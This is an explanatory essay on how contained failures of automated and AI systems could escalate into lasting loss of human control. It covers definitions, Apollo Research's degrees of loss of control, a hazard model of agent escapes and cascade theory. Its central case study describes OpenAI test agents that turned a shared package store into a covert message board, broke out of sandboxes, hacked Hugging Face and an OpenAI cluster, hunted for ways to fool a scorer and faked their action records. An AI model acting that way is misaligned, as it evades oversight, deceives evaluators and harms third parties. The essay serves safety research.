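# How Contained Failures of Automated Systems Could Lead to Lasting Loss of Human Control

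## Contained failure, escalation and lasting loss of control

Automated systems run power grids, clear payments, send software updates to millions of computers and help decide who receives a state benefit. They fail, sometimes across whole countries, but so far people have regained control. Engineers disconnect the faulty part, go back to an older version, or do the work by hand until they finish the repair. In the literature on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), "loss of control" usually means a worse situation, in which people cannot regain control of a system or can do so only at enormous cost.

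In a hypothetical outage, a faulty update stops every card terminal in a country for two days. Shops lose sales, some people go without medicine, and the outage costs billions. Then the payment company withdraws the update and the terminals work again. What would have to change for nobody to be able to reverse such an outage?

Greater damage alone would not make the loss of control lasting, because a two-week outage with ten times the losses still ends when the company withdraws the update. Other changes might, even if they added nothing to the immediate losses. The company might be unable to find every copy of the faulty software, or the software might reinstall itself. Shops might no longer take cash and banks might have closed the branches that handled it, so that switching the network off would do more harm than leaving the fault in place. Or this might be the fourth outage, and the first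 three might have used up the staff and money for dealing with it.

The payment outage as first described is a contained failure because people can still stop it and recover, even if the harm is large. In a lasting loss of control, people can no longer direct, stop or replace the systems that shape important outcomes, and have no realistic way to regain that power. Escalation is any change that makes a failure harder to reverse, whether or not the immediate damage grows.

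### Severity and persistence

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish two properties of a failure that people often lump together as "how bad it was". Severity is how many people a failure harms, and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun, which includes both keeping the system from taking further harmful actions and halting the process it has already started. They compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of falling dominoes halfway, which doesn't require standing the fallen ones back up.

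Persistence therefore doesn't cover recovery, and reversibility needs its own definition. A failure is reversible if people can both interrupt the harm and restore their power to direct, stop or replace the system behind it. A reversible failure can still cause permanent losses, such as deaths during a blackout.

Two more invented cases show that the severity of a failure and its persistence can differ widely. In the first, a fault in grid-control software blacks out thirty million people in winter, killing hundreds and costing $20 billion. The failure is severe but easy to reverse. Operators disconnect the software within the hour, restart the power stations from a written procedure, and are running the grid on last month's version of the software two days later.

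In the second, a small program copies itself onto home internet routers and uses a little of their computing power. Web pages load slightly more slowly, and over its whole life the program costs $50 million, mostly in wasted electricity. But it is still running ten years later because nobody has a list of the infected routers, many of their owners will never install an update, and neighboring routers reinfect those that have been cleaned.

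Nobody can stop the router program, but it shapes no important outcome, and persistence alone does not make a lasting loss of control. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) similarly says that an irreversible loss of control of some general-purpose AI systems "is not necessarily catastrophic". Regulators and people who classify harms also distinguish severity from reversibility. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) cites one taxonomy that lists the two separately, and notes that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats "significant impact" and difficulty of reversal as different traits of a risk.

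### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to find out what researchers mean by loss of control. They kept 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions, then narrowed these to the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate the outcome's cost in dollars. From these they derived three degrees of loss of control.

Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to contain. In one case, an AI coding system wiped a company's live database after being explicitly told not to change anything. In another, OpenAI's Operator, an AI agent (an AI system that takes a series of actions through software tools to complete a task), bought something when its user had asked only for the cheapest option. The upper limit of Deviation is about $1.4 billion, which is the inflation-adjusted value of the $1 billion threshold that a 2011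 United States government risk assessment used for a national-level cyberattack on data. Stix and colleagues do not count Deviation as loss of control.

Bounded Loss of Control covers severe damage that people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps heavy losses. Eight of the twelve scenarios fall in this category. In one of them, by Kalra and Boudreaux, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and operations at hospitals and ports slow drastically. People take the affected systems offline, and although the AI resists removal, the infrastructure slowly recovers.

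Strict Loss of Control covers events of maximal severity that nobody can ever contain. The other four scenarios belong to this category, and all end in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues stress that the lines between the degrees are rough, and one scenario can move from one degree to another. They also describe loss of control as a creeping problem. It may be hard to identify when control was lost, and society could already be on the way to a Bounded or Strict outcome before any damage appears.

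Their chart of the twelve scenarios, however, uses estimated economic cost for both axes. Cost stands in for severity on the grounds that bigger disasters cost more, and for persistence on the grounds that longer ones do. There is evidence for the second link (longer blackouts and recessions tend to cost more), but it doesn't hold for the two invented cases above. The scale is logarithmic and runs from 0 at $1 to 100 at $550 trillion. The $20 billion blackout scores 70 on both axes, and the $50 million router program scores 52 on both. The blackout therefore ranks as more persistent, although operators ended it in two days and nobody can end the router program.

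Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the two quantities do not always have to match, but judge them close enough in the twelve cases they plotted. They may well be right. But a chart with every point on the diagonal cannot show a mild failure that nobody can reverse, and a slow route to lasting loss of control could look like such a failure for years.

### When regaining control is costly, and when it is impossible

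The most widely cited definition of loss of control is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international consensus assessment of the science. It describes a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous year's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) required "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 definition includes situations where a path exists but is very costly, which Stix and colleagues remarked the 2025 wording had left open.

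Neither version covers the deleted database, since its owners had no trouble stopping the system. The EU Code of Practice comes closer. Its definition covers the risks that arise when people can no longer dependably steer a model, change it or switch it off, and sets no condition on whether they can regain that power. Stix and colleagues argue that the drafters must have meant something narrower, because the Code reserves the label "systemic risk" for harms with a significant effect on the European market.

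Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates the two cases in the 2026 definition. If control is extremely costly to regain, people need a plan for responding to the incident. If it is impossible to regain, no such plan will help, and the useful work is to change infrastructure beforehand so that regaining control would be extremely costly instead of impossible.

The costly half matches Bounded Loss of Control fairly well, but the impossible half is wider than Apollo's Strict category. Gruetzemacher notes that such outcomes last indefinitely and range from various dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity, without always involving extinction or even catastrophe. The Strict category could include some of these outcomes, since Stix and colleagues borrow its boundary from existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. However,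 they use it for extinction and leave out human disempowerment as too uncertain for their method. That uncertainty is a fair reason to leave disempowerment off a chart of dollar costs, but not to think it unlikely or unimportant. They also note that extinction's cost is unusually easy to calculate, which favoured its selection.

The scheme therefore has no proper place for an outcome in which everybody is alive, perhaps prosperous, but nobody can change where things are going. One route to this outcome is gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as institutions hand more of their work to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has little on this route in its treatment of loss of control, which covers "active" cases, where AI systems undermine human control, but not "passive" ones, where people rely on them too much. Lasting loss of control includes permanent disempowerment,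 whether it comes quickly or slowly, and whether or not any AI system acted against human control.

| What happens | Stix and colleagues | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Contained or lasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small harm, cheap to stop | Deviation | Not loss of control | Contained failure |
| Great harm; people regain control at great cost | Bounded | "Extremely costly" | Contained failure |
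| People survive but can never regain control | Out of scope | "Impossible", if AI systems undermine control | Lasting loss of control |
| Human extinction | Strict | "Impossible" | Lasting loss of control |

"Contained" refers only to whether people can stop the failure and recover from it, so a Bounded event (second row) could still kill millions.

### Control over what?

All the definitions so far concern control over an AI system. Safety engineers define such control precisely. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes a tradition in which a controller keeps a system within set safety constraints and loses control when the system leaves them. This definition works well for a reactor or an aircraft, where somebody has written down the constraints.

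In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) start from what people want control for. They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not guaranteed, and then reliably achieve them. A farmer who has a splendid harvest but cannot cook will still go hungry, they write. However well he manages his fields, he lacks control in the sense that matters to him.

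On their account, control requires four things and can fail at any of them. The operators of a power grid, for example, must be able to set goals and change them, such as supplying hospitals first when there isn't enough power for everyone. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, using meters, a control room and switches. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs the grid, a requirement that cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, calls requisite variety. Finally, the separate parts of their organisation must work towards roughly the same ends.

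People can therefore lose control without any machine gaining it, because a system that only disrupts the food supply still takes away something they need. They may also keep what they care about even when they cannot constrain every AI system. For example, the router program is entirely outside human control in the engineer's sense, but its victims can still do nearly everything they could do before. Both points apply to ordinary automation as much as to advanced AI.

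On this view, control also comes in levels, and particular people or groups hold it. During the two-day blackout, a family loses control over whether its home is warm, while the grid company and the government can still decide what happens next. Or suppose a company controls a payment network well, but the public that depends on the network has no say in it. The 2026 international definition would not apply, because it requires a system to be outside "anyone's" control and the company still controls the network. On Chin and colleagues' view, the public may well have lost control. Whether that loss is lasting depends on whether the public still has a realistic way to direct or replace the system, through a court, a new law or a rival network.

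Chin and colleagues' definition is too broad to identify lasting loss of control on its own. They acknowledge that loss of control in their sense has been possible for a very long time and requires nothing like superintelligence. Even a failed harvest would qualify, so the definition does not distinguish temporary setbacks from permanent ones. It needs the condition about regaining control that the international reports supply. Under the combined definition, lasting loss of control requires both that systems shape outcomes people care about and that people have no way to regain control.

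It is hard to establish that a loss of control is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible. If a country has not replaced a harmful system after ten years, we know only that it has not done so in that time. To call the loss permanent, one must also explain why every realistic way to recover will remain unavailable.

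### Counting the routes to a permanent loss

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three permanent endpoints: human extinction; a collapse of civilisation from which no viable recovery is possible; and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over its long-term course and any realistic means of restoring it, possibly amid material comfort. Let E stand for reaching at least one of them. Let C stand for a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation in which AI plays a part, and let Q be the chance of avoiding all three endpoints if C happens. Then

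P(E) = P(C)(1 − Q) + P(E without C)

The probability of E is the probability that both C and E occur plus the probability that E occurs without C. The probability that both occur is the probability of C multiplied by the probability of E given C, which is 1 − Q. This derivation does not assume that the causes are independent of one another.

As an invented example, suppose that over some fixed period P(C) is 10 per cent, Q is 95 per cent, and P(E without C) is 1 per cent. The first term is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, and adding 0.01 gives a total risk of 0.015, or 1.5 per cent. Two thirds of that risk comes from futures without a catastrophe, though different numbers could reverse the proportion.

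The identity is a bookkeeping device, not a forecast, and Sienicki and Sienicki give no values for its terms. It can be used to find what an argument has left out. For example, showing that societies nearly always recover from disasters gives a reason to think Q is high, but it does not address the last term, which covers permanent loss without any prior disaster. That term includes a slow handover of authority that nobody can take back, as well as a failure too small to count as C that escalates until people can no longer reverse it.

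Q can also mislead if read alone. Safety measures that mainly prevent recoverable catastrophes lower Q even as they reduce total risk, because a larger share of the remaining catastrophes is unrecoverable. Survival is also not enough for a high Q, since people may live through a catastrophe and still lose control over everything that comes after.

A contained failure could move towards a lasting loss of control through five steps, each of which needs its own evidence. The steps need not all occur, or occur in this order. Two may happen at once, and stopping a system may become too disruptive even if it never resisted removal.

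- A system crosses its first boundary, the limit, technical or by instruction, of what it has authority to affect.
- The failure spreads through connected systems, whether one breakdown causes the next or many components share the same fault.
- The system keeps running after people try to remove it.
- People could stop the system but depend on it so heavily that stopping it costs more than they will accept.
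- The failure weakens the response to later ones, by using up money, staff, trust or the alternatives that people would have fallen back on.

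## How a failure crosses its first boundary

An AI agent usually makes many attempts at a task. It runs a command, reads the result and, if the command failed, tries something else. Any attempt may take it past its boundary, so the chance of a crossing depends on both the number of attempts and the risk of each. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) expresses this as a probability model and uses it to compare 22 published incidents.

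### Attempts, stops and escapes

In Bouke's model, an agent's run ends if the agent completes the task within its authorisation, makes a safe stop, or escapes. A safe stop means that the agent halts or asks a person for help instead of continuing outside its authorisation. An escape means only that one of the agent's actions takes effect on something beyond the boundary. If the boundary blocks an attempt to cross it, the agent can try again. Without one of these three outcomes, the run continues until the agent has used up its budget, the number of attempts its operator allows.

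The hazard of an event is the chance that it happens at a given attempt, provided the run has lasted that long. Bouke splits the escape hazard into two factors:

escape hazard = chance of an out-of-scope attempt × chance that the boundary lets it take effect

Suppose 5 per cent of an agent's attempts are out of scope and the boundary fails to block one in five of these. The escape hazard is then 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. Training and instructions mostly change how often an agent tries to cross, while network isolation and permissions mostly change how often it succeeds. Isolation and permissions can also affect how often it tries, because a blocked agent may try something different, and an agent with fewer restrictions has more options to try.

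Bouke cites a study by Yu, Carroll and Bentley in which a model attempted prohibited actions in 82 per cent of runs and carried them out in 41 per cent. In another study, a model attempted them in 23 of 25 runs (92 per cent) but succeeded in only 3 (12 per cent). Counting only successes would make the second model seem much better behaved, although it tried slightly more often. Instructions also affect how often agents cross a boundary. In *The Missing Boundary*, also cited by Bouke, agents did so in 62 per cent of runs across ten high-risk domains after the experimenters had weakened the instructions. When the experimenters restored the original limits, the figure fell to zero, even though the agents still had the tools to cross.

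To get from one attempt to a whole run, let s, g and e be the hazards of completion, safe stop and escape, and let h be their sum. If the hazards stay constant, the chance of an escape within K attempts is

F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

The term (1 − h)^K is the chance that the run is still going after K attempts, so the bracket is the chance that it has ended. The fraction e/h is the share of endings that are escapes. (If an outside monitor can also end the run, its hazard becomes part of h.)

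If an agent has completion and escape hazards of 0.01 each and no safe stops, then h is 0.02. The chance that the run has ended within ten attempts is 1 − 0.98^10 = 0.183, and the chance of escape is half that, about 9 per cent. For a second agent with hazards of 0.10 each, the chance of escape within ten attempts is about 45 per cent. Both agents are as likely to finish as to escape, so the chance of escape approaches 50 per cent as attempts increase, but it rises much faster for the second agent. An operator can also use the formula to limit attempts. One who accepts a 5 per cent risk of escape from the first agent can allow it at most five attempts.

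When a task is impossible, s, the chance of success on each attempt, is zero. If the agent also never gives up, the run can end only in escape, which becomes almost certain with enough attempts. With an escape hazard of 0.01 per attempt, the chance of escape within a hundred attempts is 63 per cent. Adding a safe-stop hazard of 0.09 would keep that chance to at most 10 per cent, however long the run lasted.

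Some experimental evidence suggests that agents cheat less when they can refer a task to a person. ImpossibleBench, a benchmark by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, sets coding tasks whose tests contradict their instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Allowing OpenAI's GPT-5 to flag a task for a person cut its cheating on one set from 54 to 9 per cent. Bouke points out that the mechanism is unclear, since the option might have led the model to stop more often or to attempt fewer shortcuts in the first place.

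Real hazards are unlikely to stay constant, and nobody yet has good estimates of them. Bouke examined 102 evaluations of agents, and none published everything needed to estimate the full model, so the hazards in the worked examples are invented.

### Many agents at once

Companies often run many agents at once. If each of N agents independently has a chance F of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − (1 − F)^N. For 700 agents with a chance of 0.1 per cent each, this is 1 − 0.999^700, or about 50 per cent.

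Shared faults break the independence assumption. Suppose all 700 sandboxes (computing environments that isolate programs from other systems) use the same software, and the only way out is a flaw in it. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the flaw exists, and any agent would find it if it did. The chance of at least one escape is then 0.1 per cent instead of 50 per cent, but if one agent escapes, all 700 do. The expected number of escapes is 0.7 in both cases.

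Once an agent has found a way out and told the others, the others' chances of escape are no longer 0.1 per cent. As a starting hypothesis, one can treat agents that share their findings as a single agent with a much larger budget. Bouke stresses that this hypothesis needs testing, because sharing could also help agents complete their tasks or recognise that they should stop.

### The attack on Hugging Face

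In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in to the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A shared fault and shared information both helped them.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a known flaw in a given program to obtain a secret string. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. Each agent worked in a sandbox designed to cut it off from the internet and from the other agents. But the sandboxes shared one service, an internal store of software packages from which agents could install tools.

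In its technical report, OpenAI traces the problem to 8 May, when an agent in a training run received a task that depended on online files it could not reach. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package store, failed, and accidentally left a file there. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note in the store asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board, which nobody at OpenAI had intended. By 26 May agents had used information from the board to reach the internet. Around the same time an OpenAI team noticed some of the messages and the forbidden access.

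On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents' continued heavy traffic crashed the store on 4 July, and OpenAI found the administrator-level breach only when it investigated the crash. It took the store offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, fixed the flaw they had used and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July with a fresh copy of the store. Leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand that agents had been communicating, or why that mattered. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

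The new ExploitGym runs involved tens of thousands of agents, and on 8 July some of them found a new way to leave messages in the store. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the best account of what they did next. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells.

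Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to use could not yield the secret string. Within hours they had worked out how to compute the string for any task without using the flaw. They could have submitted it and passed, but they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI had not installed such a check, but hundreds of agents spent the following days looking for ways to fool it.

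Some of this work led the agents to Hugging Face, where they thought they might find clues about the scorer in records of other ExploitGym runs. Agents reached the open internet through a previously unknown flaw in the package store. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online, and it posted them on the board. On the morning of 11 July agents made Hugging Face's servers disclose private data, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands there. Less than 13 hours after the first command, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

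Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that were active on the board during the attack and had been there for at least four hours before it began. More than 90 per cent joined in. In their recorded reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but treated it as useful to the group. Once a few agents had found a way in, the others could read about it, so their behaviour was far from 700 independent chances of escape. However, most of the tens of thousands of agents in the new runs never used the board.

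At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The researchers do not know why, though they suspect that an outside process killed the runs. Activity had therefore already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, and it is hard to tell how much more the agents would have done if so many had not stopped the day before.

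Hugging Face had detected the intrusion with the help of its own AI monitoring, but it did not know whose agents were responsible when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert drew OpenAI's attention to unusual activity in its research systems, and on 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after its own investigation. OpenAI learned that it was the source of the attack a week after Hugging Face had stopped the attack, and eight weeks after an OpenAI team had first seen the message board.

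The companies' published dates differ slightly because they cover different events. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which includes an earlier stage in which the agents moved through other parties' systems. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face itself to 11–13 July.

#### What remained damaged

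OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages, and began to rebuild the affected servers. OpenAI later shut down the research model and paused other work. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets and applications on its site.

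Agents ran code in 41 of Hugging Face's production worker processes, downloaded four private code repositories, and copied some private data to public places on the internet. One 731-megabyte file came from a user's private account. Replacing a stolen password makes it useless, but there is no similar remedy for stolen data, and deleting the public copies does not remove any that people have already downloaded. The incident was still a contained failure in the sense used above, because people stopped the agents and regained control of the systems, even if some of the privacy loss is permanent.

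Some parts of this account are better supported than others. OpenAI investigated itself, and Wijk and colleagues did not try to confirm its report. They had access to about 1,300 full transcripts, which they believe cover the great majority of the agents on the board. However, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. They caught the model making several errors and could not rule out deception. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note a redaction.

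### Did the agents take over OpenAI's infrastructure?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has claimed that agents took over much of OpenAI's infrastructure. The claim has a basis in events separate from the Hugging Face break-in. On 19 July, agents in OpenAI's research environment gained full administrator rights over a cluster of servers in its managed cloud. They obtained access tokens for services that store secrets and control who may log in, and they created new entry points that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. It is fair to say that agents took over that cluster and the package store.

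Russell's phrase "much of OpenAI's infrastructure" seems to overstate a serious breach, though only OpenAI has published an account of its extent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) refers to "parts" of the company's internal research infrastructure and reports no effect on customer data or on how its products worked. However, OpenAI does not say what share of its research systems the agents controlled, and stolen access tokens can give access to systems beyond the machine that held them. METR and Redwood cannot settle the question because their investigation did not cover the compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

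### Impossible tasks and the ratio of 47

OpenAI reported that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the company's message board were among those 198. Bouke uses these figures to measure how strongly impossible tasks drew agents to the board.

Let D be the number of tasks discussed. The share of never-solved tasks that agents discussed is 0.93D/198, and the share of the 700 solved tasks is 0.07D/700. Dividing one by the other cancels D:

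(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47

A never-solved task was thus about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up on the board. (Bouke's text misprints the 0.07 as 0.97 in one place. That figure would have given a ratio of about 3.4, but the published calculation uses the right one.)

The ratio compares tasks rather than agents or attempts, so it doesn't measure the hazard of escape. It counts a task that one agent mentioned once the same as a task that hundreds of agents worked on for days. Discussing a task on the board also doesn't amount to attacking Hugging Face. Part of the difference may also come from time, because an agent stops once it solves its task, so one that can't solve it has longer to stumble on the board. The model would predict this even if impossible tasks didn't change how agents behaved at each attempt.

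A task that cannot be solved in the intended way may still have received a correct answer. Wijk and colleagues estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of ExploitGym's target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, but only 22 per cent of the tasks have never had a correct answer. One possible reason for the gap is that OpenAI's version accepted the right string however an agent obtained it.

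### The 22 incidents

Bouke looked for incidents made public between January 2025 and 26 September 2026 in which an agent used tools to act, or try to act, outside the scope its operator had approved. Each incident needed a primary source, such as a report by the developer or a government body. Of the 22 that qualified, 12 happened in evaluations, 6 in internal tests and 3 in training or evaluation environments that reached public services. Only one, the deletion of a company's production database, happened in ordinary use.

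In 20 of the 22 cases, the agent had an effect outside its authorised scope. The other two were experiments whose designers kept all effects inside a sandbox. These counts don't show how often boundaries fail, because people seldom report attempts that a boundary blocked. The cases are more informative about how boundaries fail. In 19 of them, the agent had internet access from an environment that its operators meant to isolate, often along with exposed credentials or a misconfigured permission.

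The agent continued instead of stopping in 13 cases, and in 5 the reports leave the matter open. The remaining four differ a good deal:

- Google's Gemini stopped in each of three intrusions once it recognised that its target was real.
- An Anthropic research model ended its attack when it realised that the machine it had broken into had nothing to do with its task.
- An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a configuration error prevented the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times.
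- In a test described in the documentation for Claude Opus 4, the agent contacted regulators and journalists on its own initiative. It asked people for help, but not people its operator had authorised it to ask, so Bouke counts this as crossing the boundary.

Bouke classes Gemini's stops as safe stops but the Anthropic research model's as a stop after an escape. Gemini had also intruded on real systems by the time it stopped, so its stops ought to be classed the same way as the research model's. In both cases, recognising the boundary limited the damage but did not prevent the crossing. The failed abort is perhaps the most useful of the four for designers, because the agent tried to stop, as they would want, but the software around it prevented it from doing so.

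Bouke's count of six impossible tasks is less firm. Two people classified the incidents independently and agreed on whether the task was possible in only 55 per cent of cases, mostly because one of them answered "unknown" in the others. In the case reported by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that no solution existed. Bouke classes that task as impossible, but AISI's wording suggests that it was possible. An agent's belief that a task is impossible may affect its behaviour more than whether the task is actually impossible.

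Bouke dates the Hugging Face incident to May 2026, when the improvised messages began, but the intrusion took place in July. The May messages also appear to have their own entry, so the audit may count part of one chain of events twice. The table gives OpenAI's date for the intrusion and otherwise follows Bouke.

| Case | Happened | Disclosed | Task possible as authorised? | Did the agent stop? |
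|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | July 2026 | July 2026 | No, for many agents | No |
| UK AISI cyber tests | July 2026 | August 2026 | Agent wrongly believed not | No |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | July 2026 | Unknown | No |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | 2026 | July 2026 | No | No |
| Anthropic research model | 2026 | July 2026 | No, the target had expired | Yes, after breaking in |
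| Google, Gemini | May 2026 | August 2026 | Unknown | Yes, after breaking in |
| OpenAI agent, Australian portal | June 2026 | September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |

The Gemini and Claude Opus 4.7 cases, and another involving Meta's Muse Spark, share a cause. All three took place in evaluations by the same company, Irregular, where the test environment had open internet access and a test target that coincided with a real system. Models from three developers crossed a boundary in much the same way, which is at least as much evidence about the test environment as about the models. The AISI case is more like the Hugging Face one. Several agents took part and improvised a shared channel, as agents did in all seven incidents that involved more than one.

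In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent reached a government statistics portal on 18 June. OpenAI detected this 54 days later, on 11 August, and the public learned of it on 24 September. The seriousness of the incident is still disputed. Bouke cites an article in The Record whose headline reports growing doubts that the agent "hacked" an Australian Medicare portal. Access without authorisation would still cross a boundary in Bouke's sense, even if the agent did not break through any security. In a worse case, the detection delay would matter because nobody could interrupt the failure until someone noticed it.

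### Whether "rogue" is the right word

Some journalists and commentators call the agents in the Hugging Face attack rogue. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, objects that 17,600 recorded actions do not make a rogue AI. That count measures only how much the agents did. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Fortune added that the models may not have considered their actions cheating.

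Later evidence contradicts that last suggestion, which dates from July. Carreira was right that the agents had no interest in damage for its own sake, but they knew that they were breaking the rules. Wijk and colleagues later published an analysis of the agents' reasoning, which found that some agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical and joined it anyway. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked entries, though all the cases found were small tests.

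The agents were "rogue" in the sense that they knowingly acted outside their authorisation, but the evidence suggests that they had not turned against people in pursuit of some independent aim. Their aim was a passing score on a test. They faked their records to deceive an automated scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent gave deceiving people as its reason. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs, because the results might help others to pass, which would be unlikely if they were intent on their own survival.

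A United Nations scientific panel nevertheless treated the incident as an early warning of loss of human control, as Bouke notes. The panel can be right even if the agents had no hostile purpose, because agents pursuing a narrow aim can still cause effects beyond their task. The agents that gained control of OpenAI's cluster on 19 July ran on a different model from those that had attacked Hugging Face. They got in with the help of keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store.

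## How a failure spreads through connected systems

In the Hugging Face attack, one agent's discovery soon became useful to hundreds of others. Ordinary automation can also turn one fault into many through dependency, common cause and feedback.

A failure spreads by dependency when one system needs another's output. A power cut can stop a water company's pumps, and the loss of water can then stop a hospital's cooling. In a common-cause failure, several components fail at the same time because they share a fault, supplier or design. A thousand pumps with the same faulty controller can all stop at midnight, even if none of them are connected. In feedback, automated systems react to each other, which can cause a failure even when no system has a fault. For example, if two shops' pricing programs each set a price slightly above the other's, both prices keep rising to an absurd level.

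Dependency and feedback can both produce a cascade, a sequence in which the failure of one component causes others to fail. Disconnecting a component can stop a cascade, but it does not protect machines that already contain the same fault. In most large accidents, failures spread by more than one route.

### Complexity and tight coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that two properties make a system prone to accidents that start small and spread. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that steps follow each other so closely that people have no time to work out what is happening or find a substitute for what failed. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a cancelled lecture can be held the following week. A nuclear power station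 is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called serious accidents in such systems "normal" because he thought they were unavoidable in the long run, however good the staff, though they might be rare.

Perrow argued that extra safety devices are only a partial remedy, since each one adds parts that can interact. Unforeseen interactions call for people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling calls for drilled, centrally planned responses, and he doubted that one organisation could do both.

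Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and their colleagues at Berkeley replied with examples of organisations that seemed to manage it, including air traffic control and the United States Navy's aircraft carriers. Carrier crews follow a strict chain of command in routine work, but when something goes wrong, whoever knows most about the problem takes charge. Even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Crews train constantly, and several people watch for the same hazard.

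These researchers chose organisations with good records, which also had generous budgets and many chances to practise the same operation. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested both theories against near misses with American nuclear weapons and found that Perrow's fitted better. The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because an accident can be unavoidable in the long run and still be very rare under good management. But rarity may not be enough when a failure must never happen even once.

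Perrow's ideas also appear in research on AI. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied methods from older safety-critical industries to an imagined AI company whose coding agents can change its own software. They point out that interactions between components can create a hazard even when no component has failed. For example, reviewers may correctly approve each of an agent's changes while nobody checks their combined effect. Tight coupling leaves little time to intervene. Monitoring in the imagined company had a 30-minute delay, so an agent might finish before anyone orders it to stop. The researchers built the company from public documents, so their findings show where to look for hazards but do not measure how common those hazards are.

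### How large a cascade becomes

Suppose each failure causes m others on average. The first failure causes m, each of those causes m more, which makes m², and so on. If m is below 1, the expected total, counting the first failure, is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

If the sum is S, then mS is the same series without its first term of 1, so S − mS = 1.

If each failure causes an average of m further failures, the expected total is 2 failures when m is 0.5, 10 when m is 0.9 and 100 when m is 0.99. Raising m by 10 per cent, from 0.9 to 0.99, makes the average cascade ten times as large. An operator who runs a grid or a market a little closer to its limits may therefore notice no difference for a long time.

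Cascades also vary widely in size around the average. Suppose each failure causes two others with probability 0.495 and none otherwise, so that m is 0.99. Just over half of all cascades then end with the first failure, but the average size is 100, so a few must be very large. Most of the time, one would expect such a system to have a long record of small failures.

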